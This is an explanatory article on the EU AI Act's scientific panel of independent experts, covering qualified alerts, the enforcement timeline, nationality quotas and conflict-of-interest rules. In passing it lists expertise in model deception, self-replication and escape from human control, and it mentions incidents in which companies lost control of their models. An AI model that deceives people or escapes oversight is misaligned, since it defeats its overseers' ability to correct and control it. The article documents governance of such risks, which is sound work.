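# The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts and its qualified alerts

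## What the panel is and why the AI Act created it

The scientific panel of independent experts is a group of 60 specialists who advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, on enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many systems. The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, which it can renew. Most members work in universities. The others, according to the Commission, work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

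A majority of the panel's members can adopt a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model, and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office then has to decide whether to investigate, and the alert may also lead the Commission to move the model into the class with the heaviest duties. The panel itself cannot fine a company, order a model off the market or compel anyone to hand over a document.

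### The rules for general-purpose AI models

Much of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and classifies them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a set of high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A model that could be built into any of these systems has no single use to classify it by, and the Act covers such models in a separate chapter.

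That chapter sets duties for providers, the companies or other bodies that develop models and place them on the EU market. Every provider must document its model for authorities and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if they offer a model there, even if only as a download or a cloud service, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent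 impact. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51 calls for measuring capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" and adds a cruder test. It presumes high impact capabilities once a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. The provider of a model above that threshold may still argue, based on what the model can do, that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

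### Why the Act provides for outside warnings

This arrangement depends heavily on what providers report. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and it knows its own training compute, which outsiders can usually only estimate. A company might choose not to report a model, or might honestly believe that the model does not qualify. Under *Recital 113* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission should have the power to formally designate a qualifying model as a systemic-risk model if the Commission had not known of it or the provider had failed to notify. Qualified alerts from the panel should make the AI Office aware of such models, in addition to the AI Office's own monitoring.

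A harder case is a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that is as capable as models above that threshold. Article 51 allows for this by listing algorithmic improvements as a reason to revise the threshold. Identifying such a model requires testing it, or knowing enough to interpret other people's test results, because counting operations won't reveal its capabilities. This work calls for researchers more than lawyers. The Commission recruited with that in mind, and says the members' fields include the evaluation of model capabilities, offensive cyber risk, the security of providers and the measurement of compute.

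The European Commission's text of *Article 90* also lets the panel send an alert on grounds other than classification, where it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. This is probably the ground that matters for the largest developers, because the compute presumption tends to cover their leading models anyway, and the open question is what those models might do.

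### Who does what

The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Official texts on the panel switch between "the AI Office" and "the Commission" because the two are legally the same body: the Act treats a reference to either as a reference to the other.

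National market surveillance authorities are mostly responsible for checking whether AI systems on their own markets comply with the Act. However, the AI Office oversees compliance with the transparency rules and the bans on prohibited practices for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose AI model, such as a model developer's own chatbot, and for systems inside very large online platforms.

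Member states give their views through the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board), which is made up of their representatives. In March 2026, for example, the Board discussed the priorities for implementing the Act at a meeting chaired by the Cypriot presidency of the EU (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). The Board has no vote on whether the panel issues an alert, but the AI Office must inform it before using its powers in response to one.

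Companies and campaigners are represented on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. Its five permanent members are the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standardisation bodies (FRA, 2026). The Commission chose the other 174 members from more than 700 applications across industry, civil society and academia. The forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards. Its members may represent an interest, whereas panel members sit in a personal capacity and must be independent of any provider.

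artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer from a website devoted to the Act, groups the Board, the forum and the panel together as the Act's three advisory bodies. The label undersells the panel a little. Its detailed rules are in the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and they oblige the AI Office to process a complete alert within two weeks, either by launching measures or by closing the alert. Ordinary advice puts the AI Office under no such obligation.

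### The panel's tasks

Article 68(3) of the Act sets out what the panel is for. In plain words, and in the order of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the tasks are:

- alerting the AI Office to general-purpose AI models that may pose systemic risks at EU level;
- helping to develop tools and methods, benchmarks included, for evaluating what general-purpose AI models and systems can do;
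- advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class;
- advising on the classification of general-purpose AI models and systems more widely;
- contributing to other tools and templates for applying the rules;
- supporting market surveillance authorities that ask for help;
- supporting market surveillance that crosses national borders;
- supporting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission settles disputes over a measure that one country has taken against an AI system.

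Most of these tasks concern general-purpose AI models, but the last three cover AI systems of all kinds. According to the Implementing Regulation, the panel's help to national authorities is meant to reinforce the capacity that member states need to enforce the Act. A country that employs few AI specialists can in principle use the panel's experts.

The list is open-ended because Article 68 has the panel advise and support the AI Office with these tasks "in particular". Some of the panel's early work falls outside the named items. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members met on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, and afterwards contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may also appoint individual members to evaluate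 a model on its behalf. This is separate from the panel's own tasks, and the Commission has to check that it does not compromise the member's existing work for the panel.

### From the Act's adoption to the first members

The European Parliament endorsed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, did so on 21 May. According to European Sources Online, a catalogue of EU documents, the Act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most of its provisions due to apply later, in stages.

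Article 68 left the details of the panel to the Commission, which adopted the Implementing Regulation on 7 March 2025. Article 2 of the regulation established the panel. The panel legally existed from 30 March 2025, when the regulation took effect, but it had no members for the next fourteen months.

The European Commission opened the call for experts on 16 June 2025, with a deadline of 14 September, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that same day as the date by which the Board, the Advisory Forum and the panel had to be in place. The panel missed that date because applications stayed open for another six weeks. The Commission presented the 60 members, together with the Advisory Forum, on 1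 June 2026, eight and a half months after applications closed, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026.

### The year before enforcement

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. In August 2026 it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

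The Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor general-purpose AI models until its full powers arrived, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex on 23 July 2025. The Commission took the view that from August 2025 the AI Office could act on qualified alerts to assess systemic risks and model capabilities, even with few formal tools. Bertuzzi called the mechanism key to encouraging AI companies to adopt the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, presumably because a company would sign more readily if independent experts could draw official attention to its models before the Commission had its full powers.

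It is unclear whether the law allowed this. Article 90, which governs alerts, is in Chapter IX of the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the early starting date of 2 August 2025 covers Chapter V (the duties on model providers), Chapter VII (the governance bodies, including the panel) and a few other parts. Chapter IX is not among them, so the default date of 2 August 2026 applies. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's analysis from March 2025, reached this conclusion for Articles 88 to 93. On that reading, the panel's power to send an alert and the AI Office's power to follow it up began on the same day, so the panel could not send alerts before the Office could act on them.

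Article 68 lists alerts among the panel's tasks, and Article 51 allows the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk after a qualified alert. Both provisions applied from August 2025. One could argue that an alert that year might have led to a designation, though not to a compulsory request for documents. This reading seems defensible but slightly strained, because both articles depend on alerts whose conditions Article 90 sets.

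The argument hardly mattered, because the panel had no members to send an alert for 303 of the 365 days between the start of the duties and the start of the powers. Members were in place for the last 62 days, but they had to nominate a chair and adopt rules of procedure before they could settle into routine work. At their second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, they were still discussing the scope of the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

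Instead, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the two sides discussed how a company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. Most of the relevant providers had signed the code of practice, so both sides could work from an agreed text.

It is hard to judge how much was lost. The loss to enforcement was probably small, because an alert in January 2026, for example, would have reached an office that could not yet demand documents in response. The loss of independent scrutiny looks more serious. Companies were describing their own safety practices to the AI Office, and for ten of the twelve months before enforcement began, the 60 outside specialists the Commission had meant to rely on for warnings were not yet in post. Simmons & Simmons suggest a more lenient standard, citing a recital that says the governance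 rules applied a year early so that the institutions would be operational before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By that standard, the Commission appointed the panel with two months to spare.

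## Selecting the sixty members

The European Commission chose the panel's members from people who answered a public call. Its Implementing Regulation caps the panel at 60 members. The Commission sets the number for each term, and must consult the Board and consider the expected workload and the expertise needed. For the first term it chose the maximum. It may revise the cap in a later review of the regulation, once it has experience with a panel of this size.

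### The call for applications

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and for professional experience and "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects. Applicants also had to be independent of any AI provider. Accepting experience in place of a PhD probably widened the pool of applicants, because much of the testing of advanced models happens in companies and small non-profits, where people can build a strong record without an academic career.

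Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, for example through benchmarks, adversarial testing or studies of how much a model helps a person with a task;
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use);
- technical safeguards and company practices, from safety training and watermarks to incident response and internal audits;
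- risks from misuse and deployment, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, mass manipulation, discrimination and harm to fundamental rights;
- offensive cyber risks, such as models that find and exploit software flaws;
- providers' own security, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication or escape from human control;
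- measuring training compute and verifying what companies claim about it.

Most of these fields are technical, but the one on misuse and deployment is broad enough to include a lawyer or a social scientist. Nearly all the fields concern general-purpose AI models, and the Commission explained in the call that it wanted this expertise because the rules for those models were starting to apply. The Implementing Regulation also mentions expertise in applied sectors and in equality. The difference could matter when a national authority asks for help with, say, CV-sorting software, since the Commission did not recruit with that kind of product in mind.

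Applicants submitted a statement of motivation of up to two pages, a CV of preferably no more than four, and a declaration of interests, without which the Commission would reject the application. They could write in any official EU language, although the panel works in English. They could also attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. Governments could therefore back candidates but had no right to nominate them. Hundreds of people applied, according to Kai Zenner's *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025).

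The Commission had to aim for gender balance as far as possible when choosing the members. Under the regulation, if two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. This rule reserves no places, and its effect depends on how often the Commission judges two candidates to be equally qualified. Judging by first names, which are only a rough guide, about 25 of the 60 members are women.

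### Terms, replacements and the chair

The first term runs until the end of May 2028, and the regulation sets no limit on how often the Commission can renew a member's appointment. Applicants who met the criteria but did not get a place went onto a reserve list, which is valid for the same two years.

The Commission draws on the reserve list if a member resigns or if it dismisses one, for example for losing their independence or breaching confidentiality. In the call, it added that it can also dismiss a member who can no longer contribute effectively. The replacement serves the rest of the term. If nobody on the list is suitable, the Commission can open a new call.

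When the Commission replaces a panel member, it should try to preserve the panel's expertise, geographical spread and gender balance. This could be difficult because sixteen EU and EEA countries have only one national on the panel. If that person leaves, the best-qualified compatriot on the reserve list may specialise in a different field.

The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair from among themselves by simple majority, which takes 31 votes on a panel of 60. The Commission then appoints them, though the regulation doesn't specify whether it may reject a recommendation. Both posts last as long as the panel's term and are renewable only once, so a chair can serve for up to four years, while an ordinary member could in principle stay much longer.

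The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish professor at the University of Cambridge, for chair and Nicolas Moës, who is Belgian, for vice-chair. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention their formal appointment.

### The nationality rules in numbers

The nationality rules constrained the Commission more than the gender rule did. They cover 30 countries: the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These three belong to both the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them. Switzerland is in EFTA but not the EEA, so a Swiss expert counts as coming from outside the 30 countries. The Commission obscured this distinction when it announced the call, saying that 80% of the experts had to come from "the EU or EFTA Member States".

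At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the 30 countries. On a panel of 60, that means at least 48 people, leaving at most 12 places for everyone else. Each of the 30 countries should also have at least one national on the panel, and none may have more than three. One national from each country would fill 30 of the 48 places, leaving 18 for second and third nationals.

The minimum of one per country has two exceptions. The Commission can leave a country out if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if it could not otherwise cover the relevant areas of expertise well enough. The four-fifths rule has no exception. The maximum of three probably has none either, since it applies "in any event" according to the regulation's preamble.

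Counting the nationalities on the Commission's November list gives these results:

| Rule | What it means for 60 members | Members on the list |
|---|---|---|
| At least four-fifths from the EU and the three EEA-EFTA states | 48 or more | 49 (81.7%) |
| The rest from other countries | 12 or fewer | 11 (18.3%) |
| At least one national per EU or EEA-EFTA state, with exceptions | 30 countries | 29 countries; none from Liechtenstein |
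| No more than three nationals per EU or EEA-EFTA state | 3 | 3 from each of seven countries; fewer from the others |

Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three members each. Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania have two each. The other 14 member states, Norway and Iceland have one each. Of the 11 members from elsewhere, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Either exception could explain Liechtenstein's absence, though a lack of qualified applicants seems more likely for such a small country.

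The panel satisfies the four-fifths rule with one person to spare. If the Commission replaced two departing members from EU countries with Americans, for instance, the share would fall to 47 out of 60 and break the rule. The article on composition does not cover how to count people with two nationalities, and the published list gives one country for each member.

The membership appears not to have changed since June. That month the Italian news site Corriere Comunicazioni reproduced the Commission's list and described it as a list of 60 people, but printed only 59 names, leaving out Cassidy Nelson, the Australian member. If Nelson had replaced somebody over the summer, the June list would probably include a person who has since left, but all 59 names are also on the November list. The site most likely dropped Nelson's name when copying.

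### Where the members work and what they study

Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. All ten work at universities or research institutes, including Linköping University, the University of Amsterdam, Gdańsk University of Technology and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany (ELLIS, 2026). This fits the Commission's statement that most members work in academia.

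Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Of the three Italians, Alessandro Abate is at Oxford and Lorenzo Pacchiardi at Cambridge. Only Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University in Rome, lives and works in Italy, according to *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*, an article on the Italian news site Key4biz. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who all have posts there. Because they count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, they take up three of the 12 places open to outsiders.

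Five of the sixty members have links to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, an unusually large share for one research centre. According to the university, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo work there, and Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto are former members. The centre is in a country that has left the EU, but the five are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so all of them count towards the four-fifths. The regulation caps the number of members per country but not per institution. People who have worked together may find it easier to agree on methods, but they may also share assumptions about which risks matter most.

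When the European Commission announced the appointments, it said the members had experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. Some work directly on the dangers of advanced models. Mantas Mazeika, a Lithuanian, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. According to CAIS, he has contributed to a benchmark for measuring and reducing malicious use of AI, and to research on safeguards that are hard to remove from models whose weights anyone can download.

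Other members come from more distant fields. Abate's post at Oxford is in verification and control, which includes proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified. Michèle Finck is a law professor and Judith Simon a philosopher. Quattrociocchi is known for research on disinformation and polarisation online. He told Key4biz that the panel's task was not only about large language models, and that what mattered was whether people could define and measure an AI system's reliability before delegating work to it. That concern is rather different from worrying about models that deceive their developers, although both would lead to an interest in better tests.

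### The dispute over national quotas

Seven months before the appointments, Zenner argued that the nationality rules could leave the panel short of the experts it needed. He is head of office to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, but was writing in a personal capacity. The Commission needed the member states' approval to adopt the Implementing Regulation, and by his account they used this leverage to secure national quotas. He thought the quotas unrealistic because the field of advanced AI research is young and has few specialists. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the most advanced models.

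Zenner thought that earlier European expert groups had consisted of AI generalists who were comfortable in public policy discussions but far from the technology, and that their results had been mixed. He therefore wanted researchers who had followed the most advanced models closely and tested companies' claims, and he would accept some ties to industry to get them. He urged the Commission to use the exceptions to the one-per-country minimum and not to "blindly trust the member states' recommendations".

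The preamble to the Implementing Regulation supports part of this account. According to the preamble, the rules accord with the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee, through which member states vote on such measures. It does not identify who asked for the quotas, and Zenner's statement is the main evidence on that point. Article 68 of the AI Act, which the Parliament had also approved, already required fair geographical representation, so if Zenner is right, the governments turned a general principle into fixed numbers.

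There is a reasonable case for choosing members from many countries. An alert from the panel can lead to action against a company that operates in every member state, and governments may be more willing to accept the result if the experts do not all come from a few large countries. Smaller states may also rely more on the panel's help, and a member who knows their language and institutions could be useful to them.

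ELLIS described each of its ten researchers on the panel as "representing" a country, although members sit in a personal capacity. Corriere Comunicazioni acknowledged that the three Italian members did not formally represent Italy, but still called their presence a signal for Italian industry.

Judging by the appointments, Zenner's main fear was exaggerated. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and several people from the testing organisations Zenner had in mind, which are independent of the large AI companies and study how advanced models behave. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Hobbhahn is German and Wijk is Swedish, so both count towards the four-fifths.

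The four-fifths rule may have had very little effect on who was selected. It allowed the Commission to appoint 12 people from outside the EU and the EEA, and the Commission appointed 11. If the rule had kept out other outsiders whom the Commission badly wanted, the Commission would probably have filled all 12 places, though it may have left one open to make later replacements easier.

The cap of three experts per country is more likely to have kept strong candidates off the panel. Seven countries, including Germany and Sweden, reached the cap, and the Commission could not appoint a fourth expert from any of them, however good the candidate. Nobody outside the Commission can say how often this happened, because the regulation requires it to publish the names of the experts it appointed but not of the candidates it rejected.

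The effect of the one-per-country minimum is also hard to measure. Every member state got a place, so the Commission did not take Zenner's advice to make real use of the exceptions. Some members would surely have been strong candidates without any quota. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only Irish national on the panel, and the other members wanted him as chair. For others, it is impossible to tell without knowing who else applied.

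The quotas did less damage than Zenner expected, largely because researchers move between countries. The rules go by nationality, so the Commission can fill a small country's place with someone who works at a leading centre abroad, such as Mazeika. This makes expertise easier to find, but it weakens one argument for quotas, which is that they give small states an expert with local knowledge. A Lithuanian who works for an American non-profit may know no more about the market surveillance authority in Vilnius than a Dane or a Canadian would.

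Zenner also wanted members in their twenties and thirties who were close to the development of advanced models and would do the work themselves, and he warned against "a panel of retirees". He credited much of the adoption of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to vice-chairs who had hands-on expertise and worked long hours. The list of members does not give ages, but their job titles suggest a range of seniority. Quattrociocchi is a full professor, Pacchiardi is an assistant research professor, and MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026) places Samwald, one of the two Austrians, at the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Mazeika joined CAIS only in 2024. The panel therefore includes some researchers who are still active in the field, but it is unclear how many of the 60 are as young as Zenner wanted.

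## Keeping members independent of AI companies

People who know the most advanced AI models well have often worked for the companies that build them, tested models for those companies under contract or accepted research money from them. None of these ties automatically keeps a person off the panel. The rules forbid a few ties during a member's term, require members to declare many others, and leave the Commission to decide which of the declared ties matter.

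### The legal test

Article 68(2)(b) of the AI Act requires members to be able to show that they are independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. These providers include the developers of the leading models and small firms that sell CV-sorting software.

Under Article 68(4), members must carry out their tasks impartially and objectively, and may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone". Each member must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. "Anyone" must include the Commission, but the Act requires members to be independent only of providers. Alessandro Abate, a panel member, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

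Under Article 10 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, a member can be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity" throughout the term.

These last words may limit the ban to jobs and contracts that could sway a member, or they may limit only the ban on contracts. They may also just explain why the regulation bans all such ties. That reading would be absurd, because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider, and the ban would then exclude most AI researchers. So the words probably limit the ban, at least for contracts.

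The European Commission's call for applications was stricter than the regulation. Candidates could have no job or contract with a provider, either when they applied or during the term. The regulation is binding law and the call only sets selection criteria under it, so the regulation's wording should decide whether a sitting member may keep a contract. The stricter wording still let the Commission turn a candidate away without having to show that a contract would influence them.

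Read literally, the ban on employment could remove members who have never had anything to do with an AI company. Most members work in universities, and a university that places its own model on the EU market could count as a provider, which would make every professor there a provider's employee. If the limiting words apply to jobs as well as contracts, the Commission can ignore most such cases and act only when, for example, the panel has to assess the university's own model.

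### What members have to declare

Members must declare any interest that may compromise their independence, or that people may reasonably perceive as doing so. Appearances therefore count, even when the member is certain of being unbiased. The European Commission attached a form to the call, and applicants had to use it to declare:

- jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal representation in the past five years;
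- any part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on a scientific advisory body's output, in the past five years;
- research support in the past five years, whether it went to the applicant or to their research institution, including fellowships and non-monetary help;
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or shares carrying at least 5% of the votes;
- patents, copyrights and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
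- expert opinions or testimony given on an organisation's behalf in regulatory, legislative or court proceedings, and posts in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion in the field;
- relevant interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents;
- anything else that others could see as undermining the applicant's independence.

The questions on jobs, decision-making and research support cover any organisation "with an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel", including governments and non-profits. The question on investments covers only businesses and other organisations that get much of their funding from commercial sources. The definition of close family does not include an applicant's brother or a partner in an unregistered relationship. If such a person works at an AI company, applicants should probably mention them under the last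 heading, but they have to decide for themselves.

Members must update the declaration before their appointment and whenever their circumstances change. By signing the form, they also promise to report upcoming activities, so a member who has agreed to join an AI company should tell the Commission before starting the job. Members declare on their honour that the form is accurate, and the AI Office can check it against publicly available information, such as publications.

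The European Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies in one document, which anyone who knows about the panel can easily download from its page. However, applicants were told that technical measures would keep their forms out of search results, so people who search for a member's name probably won't find the declarations. This protects relatives whose interests appear on the forms, but it also reduces the public scrutiny that the Commission gives as its reason for publishing them.

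### How the Commission handles a conflict

Commission officials review each form and decide whether a declared interest could compromise the person's work, or appear to. If they find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or attach restrictions to it. According to the European Commission, these restrictions can exclude a member from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from discussing and voting on a particular item.

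Once the panel is at work, its Secretariat identifies and manages conflicts of interest. The AI Office runs the Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Commission must take possible conflicts into account when it appoints members to a task. A member who can no longer do the task effectively must notify the Commission, which appoints somebody else.

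This check is weaker when members start work on an alert themselves, as the European Commission's regulation allows, because the Commission does not have to appoint them first. The Secretariat's general duty still applies, and the panel's rules of procedure must include rules to secure independence. The regulation requires the Secretariat to publish those rules, but the Commission's page on the panel did not mention them when last updated on 5 November 2026.

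Recusal can also make it harder to issue an alert. If ten of the 60 members stood aside, supporters would still need 31 votes from the remaining 50, unless the rules of procedure allow a smaller total. A member who stood aside because of a tie to a company would then have the same effect on the result as one who voted against an alert about that company.

The heaviest sanction for breaching the independence rules is dismissal by the AI Office, which may choose a milder measure instead. Under the European Commission's regulation, a missing or outdated declaration also counts as a breach, so a member could be dismissed for not declaring an interest that the Commission would have accepted.

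### Five hard cases

The five cases below are invented and describe no particular member.

Suppose a member left an AI company last year and still owns shares in it. The regulation does not bar former employees and sets no cooling-off period, so a researcher could apply the day after resigning. The member must declare the job, because it ended less than five years ago, and must declare the shares if they are above either threshold. Buying a listed company's shares through a broker involves no agreement with the company, but shares in a private company often come with one, for example on when an employee may sell. A former employee may also still owe the company confidentiality. These are contracts with a provider, and a large enough holding could plainly affect a person's judgement. The rules don't make clear whether such a contract breaches the ban, or whether "current investments" include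 share options that the member cannot use yet.

An academic with a company grant is less likely to breach the ban if the company signed the grant agreement with the university, because the ban concerns contracts with the member. A personal consultancy for the same company would be the kind of contract the regulation targets. The member must declare the grant even if it went to colleagues, because the form covers support for the "research entity to which you belong". That might mean a laboratory, a department or a whole university, and in a large university the difference could be dozens of grants. The member must also declare free access to a model, which is non-monetary support. If the academic has to sign a confidentiality agreement to test a model before release, the access may also involve a contract. The Commission would then have to judge whether fear of losing access could make the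 academic reluctant to criticise the company.

The rules hardly address members who work for a testing organisation. If a provider pays the organisation to test its models, the contract is with the organisation, so on a literal reading the member breaks no rule. A self-employed tester who did the same work would probably breach the ban. An employed member must declare the job, but the form does not specifically require them to name the employer's clients or say how much those clients pay. Testing fees hardly count as "research support", so the income might appear only under the catch-all heading. Seniority should matter, since a founder who negotiates the contracts has more at stake than a junior researcher on another project, but Article 10 does not distinguish between them. The Commission could argue that the Act's broader requirement of independence covers the founder anyway.

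A member's organisation may also have investigated an incident at an AI company, which is close to the panel's current work on the loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules allow this unless the company employed the member or had a contract with them. The member must declare their job at the organisation, and perhaps also any official position in which they have argued publicly for the findings. The investigation could bias them for or against the company, because an organisation that relied on the company's cooperation may want to keep its goodwill, while one that published severe criticism may want the panel to confirm it. The rules do not say whether having already reached a conclusion counts as a conflict of interest. The member could reasonably explain the investigation to the panel and leave others to assess it.

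A foundation known for warning about catastrophic AI risk, or for dismissing it, might pay for a member's research. Article 10's ban does not apply, because the foundation is not a provider. The member must declare the grant, because the form covers support from non-profits with an interest in the panel's field, and must not take instructions from the foundation about the panel's work. The rules leave open whether the foundation's opinions create a conflict. The form does cover posts in which a person "defended an opinion" in the field, but people who have shaped the debate about AI will often have held one, so the Commission learns little from that declaration. Members also do not have to say where a foundation's money comes from, which could matter if it came from shares in an AI company.

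### The dilemma over expertise and trust

The argument about industry ties depends on four premises:

1. Judging how dangerous an advanced model is takes detailed and current knowledge of how companies build and test such models.
2. Much of that knowledge belongs to the companies' employees and former employees, and to outsiders whom the companies pay or give access.
3. People with such ties may favour a company, or others may reasonably suspect that they do.
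4. A warning from the panel is useful only if those who have to act on it trust the people who issued it.

If all four hold, a strict rule costs the panel expertise and a loose one costs it trust.

Insiders know more than outsiders about some matters than about others. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a released model by testing it, but they cannot see how a company trained it or what its internal tests found. The AI Office can demand documents on these matters, which makes the panel somewhat less reliant on insiders. The Commission also filled all 60 places under a call that excluded anyone with a current job or contract at a provider, and several members come from organisations that test advanced models. This suggests that the panel can exclude people with current ties and still find enough experts. Excluding people with past ties as well would lose far more expertise, and the Commission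 listed industry experience among the members' strengths when it announced the panel.

Industry ties can also make a person hostile to a company rather than lenient towards it. A former employee may have left after a quarrel, and a shareholder in one AI company may gain from an alert about a rival's model. These possibilities are a further reason to manage conflicts of interest.

*Independent Evaluations*, by NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, calls independence crucial to public confidence in the results of AI evaluations. It quotes a commenter who saw a clear conflict of interest in developers certifying their own software. Few people would dispute that, but it is much less obvious how far the same suspicion should extend to a professor who once held a company grant.

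Zenner argued that the best people in the field often have contact with industry through grants, testing contracts or policy work, and that this is tolerable if the panel is impartial as a group and has a "decent number" of members without such ties. The regulation is somewhat stricter, since it forbids a member from personally holding a testing contract that could affect their independence. The Commission judges members one by one, and no rule requires the panel to be impartial as a group or sets how many members must be free of industry ties.

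His answer is plausible for the panel's general discussions, in which members with no stake can challenge those who have one. For alerts, a decent number would have to mean at least 31 members without ties, because if 30 members had ties and opposed an alert, the other 30 could not adopt it. His answer works less well for drafting opinions, which is normally done by a rapporteur and two contributors. If all three have received money from the same company, the impartiality of the wider panel is little help.

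Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) take a stricter position in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critique of the United Nations' forty-member scientific panel on AI. They object that the panel names its donors without giving amounts, conditions or the split between money and help in kind, and that it publishes no declarations of members' interests. They argue that naming a donor does nothing to manage the donor's influence, and that the public should not have to take scientists' independence on trust. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel.

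By this standard the EU panel does better than the UN's, because each member's declaration is public and names organisations and dates. But members do not have to state amounts, so a travel grant and a five-year research programme could look much the same on the form. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the UN panel for relying on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. The EU panel faces the same problem, because even an expert with no ties to AI companies may still have to work from a company's own test results.

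### Shared funding and shared outlook

Sixty people could each pass the independence test and still have much in common. Ten panel members belong to the ELLIS network, for example, and five have links to one centre at the University of Cambridge. Three members, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were among the nine chairs and vice-chairs for the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They may now advise the AI Office on companies that follow a text they helped to write. None of these ties is a conflict of interest involving an AI company. Membership of a network is also poor evidence of what somebody thinks, and ELLIS is broad enough to include people who disagree about almost everything in AI.

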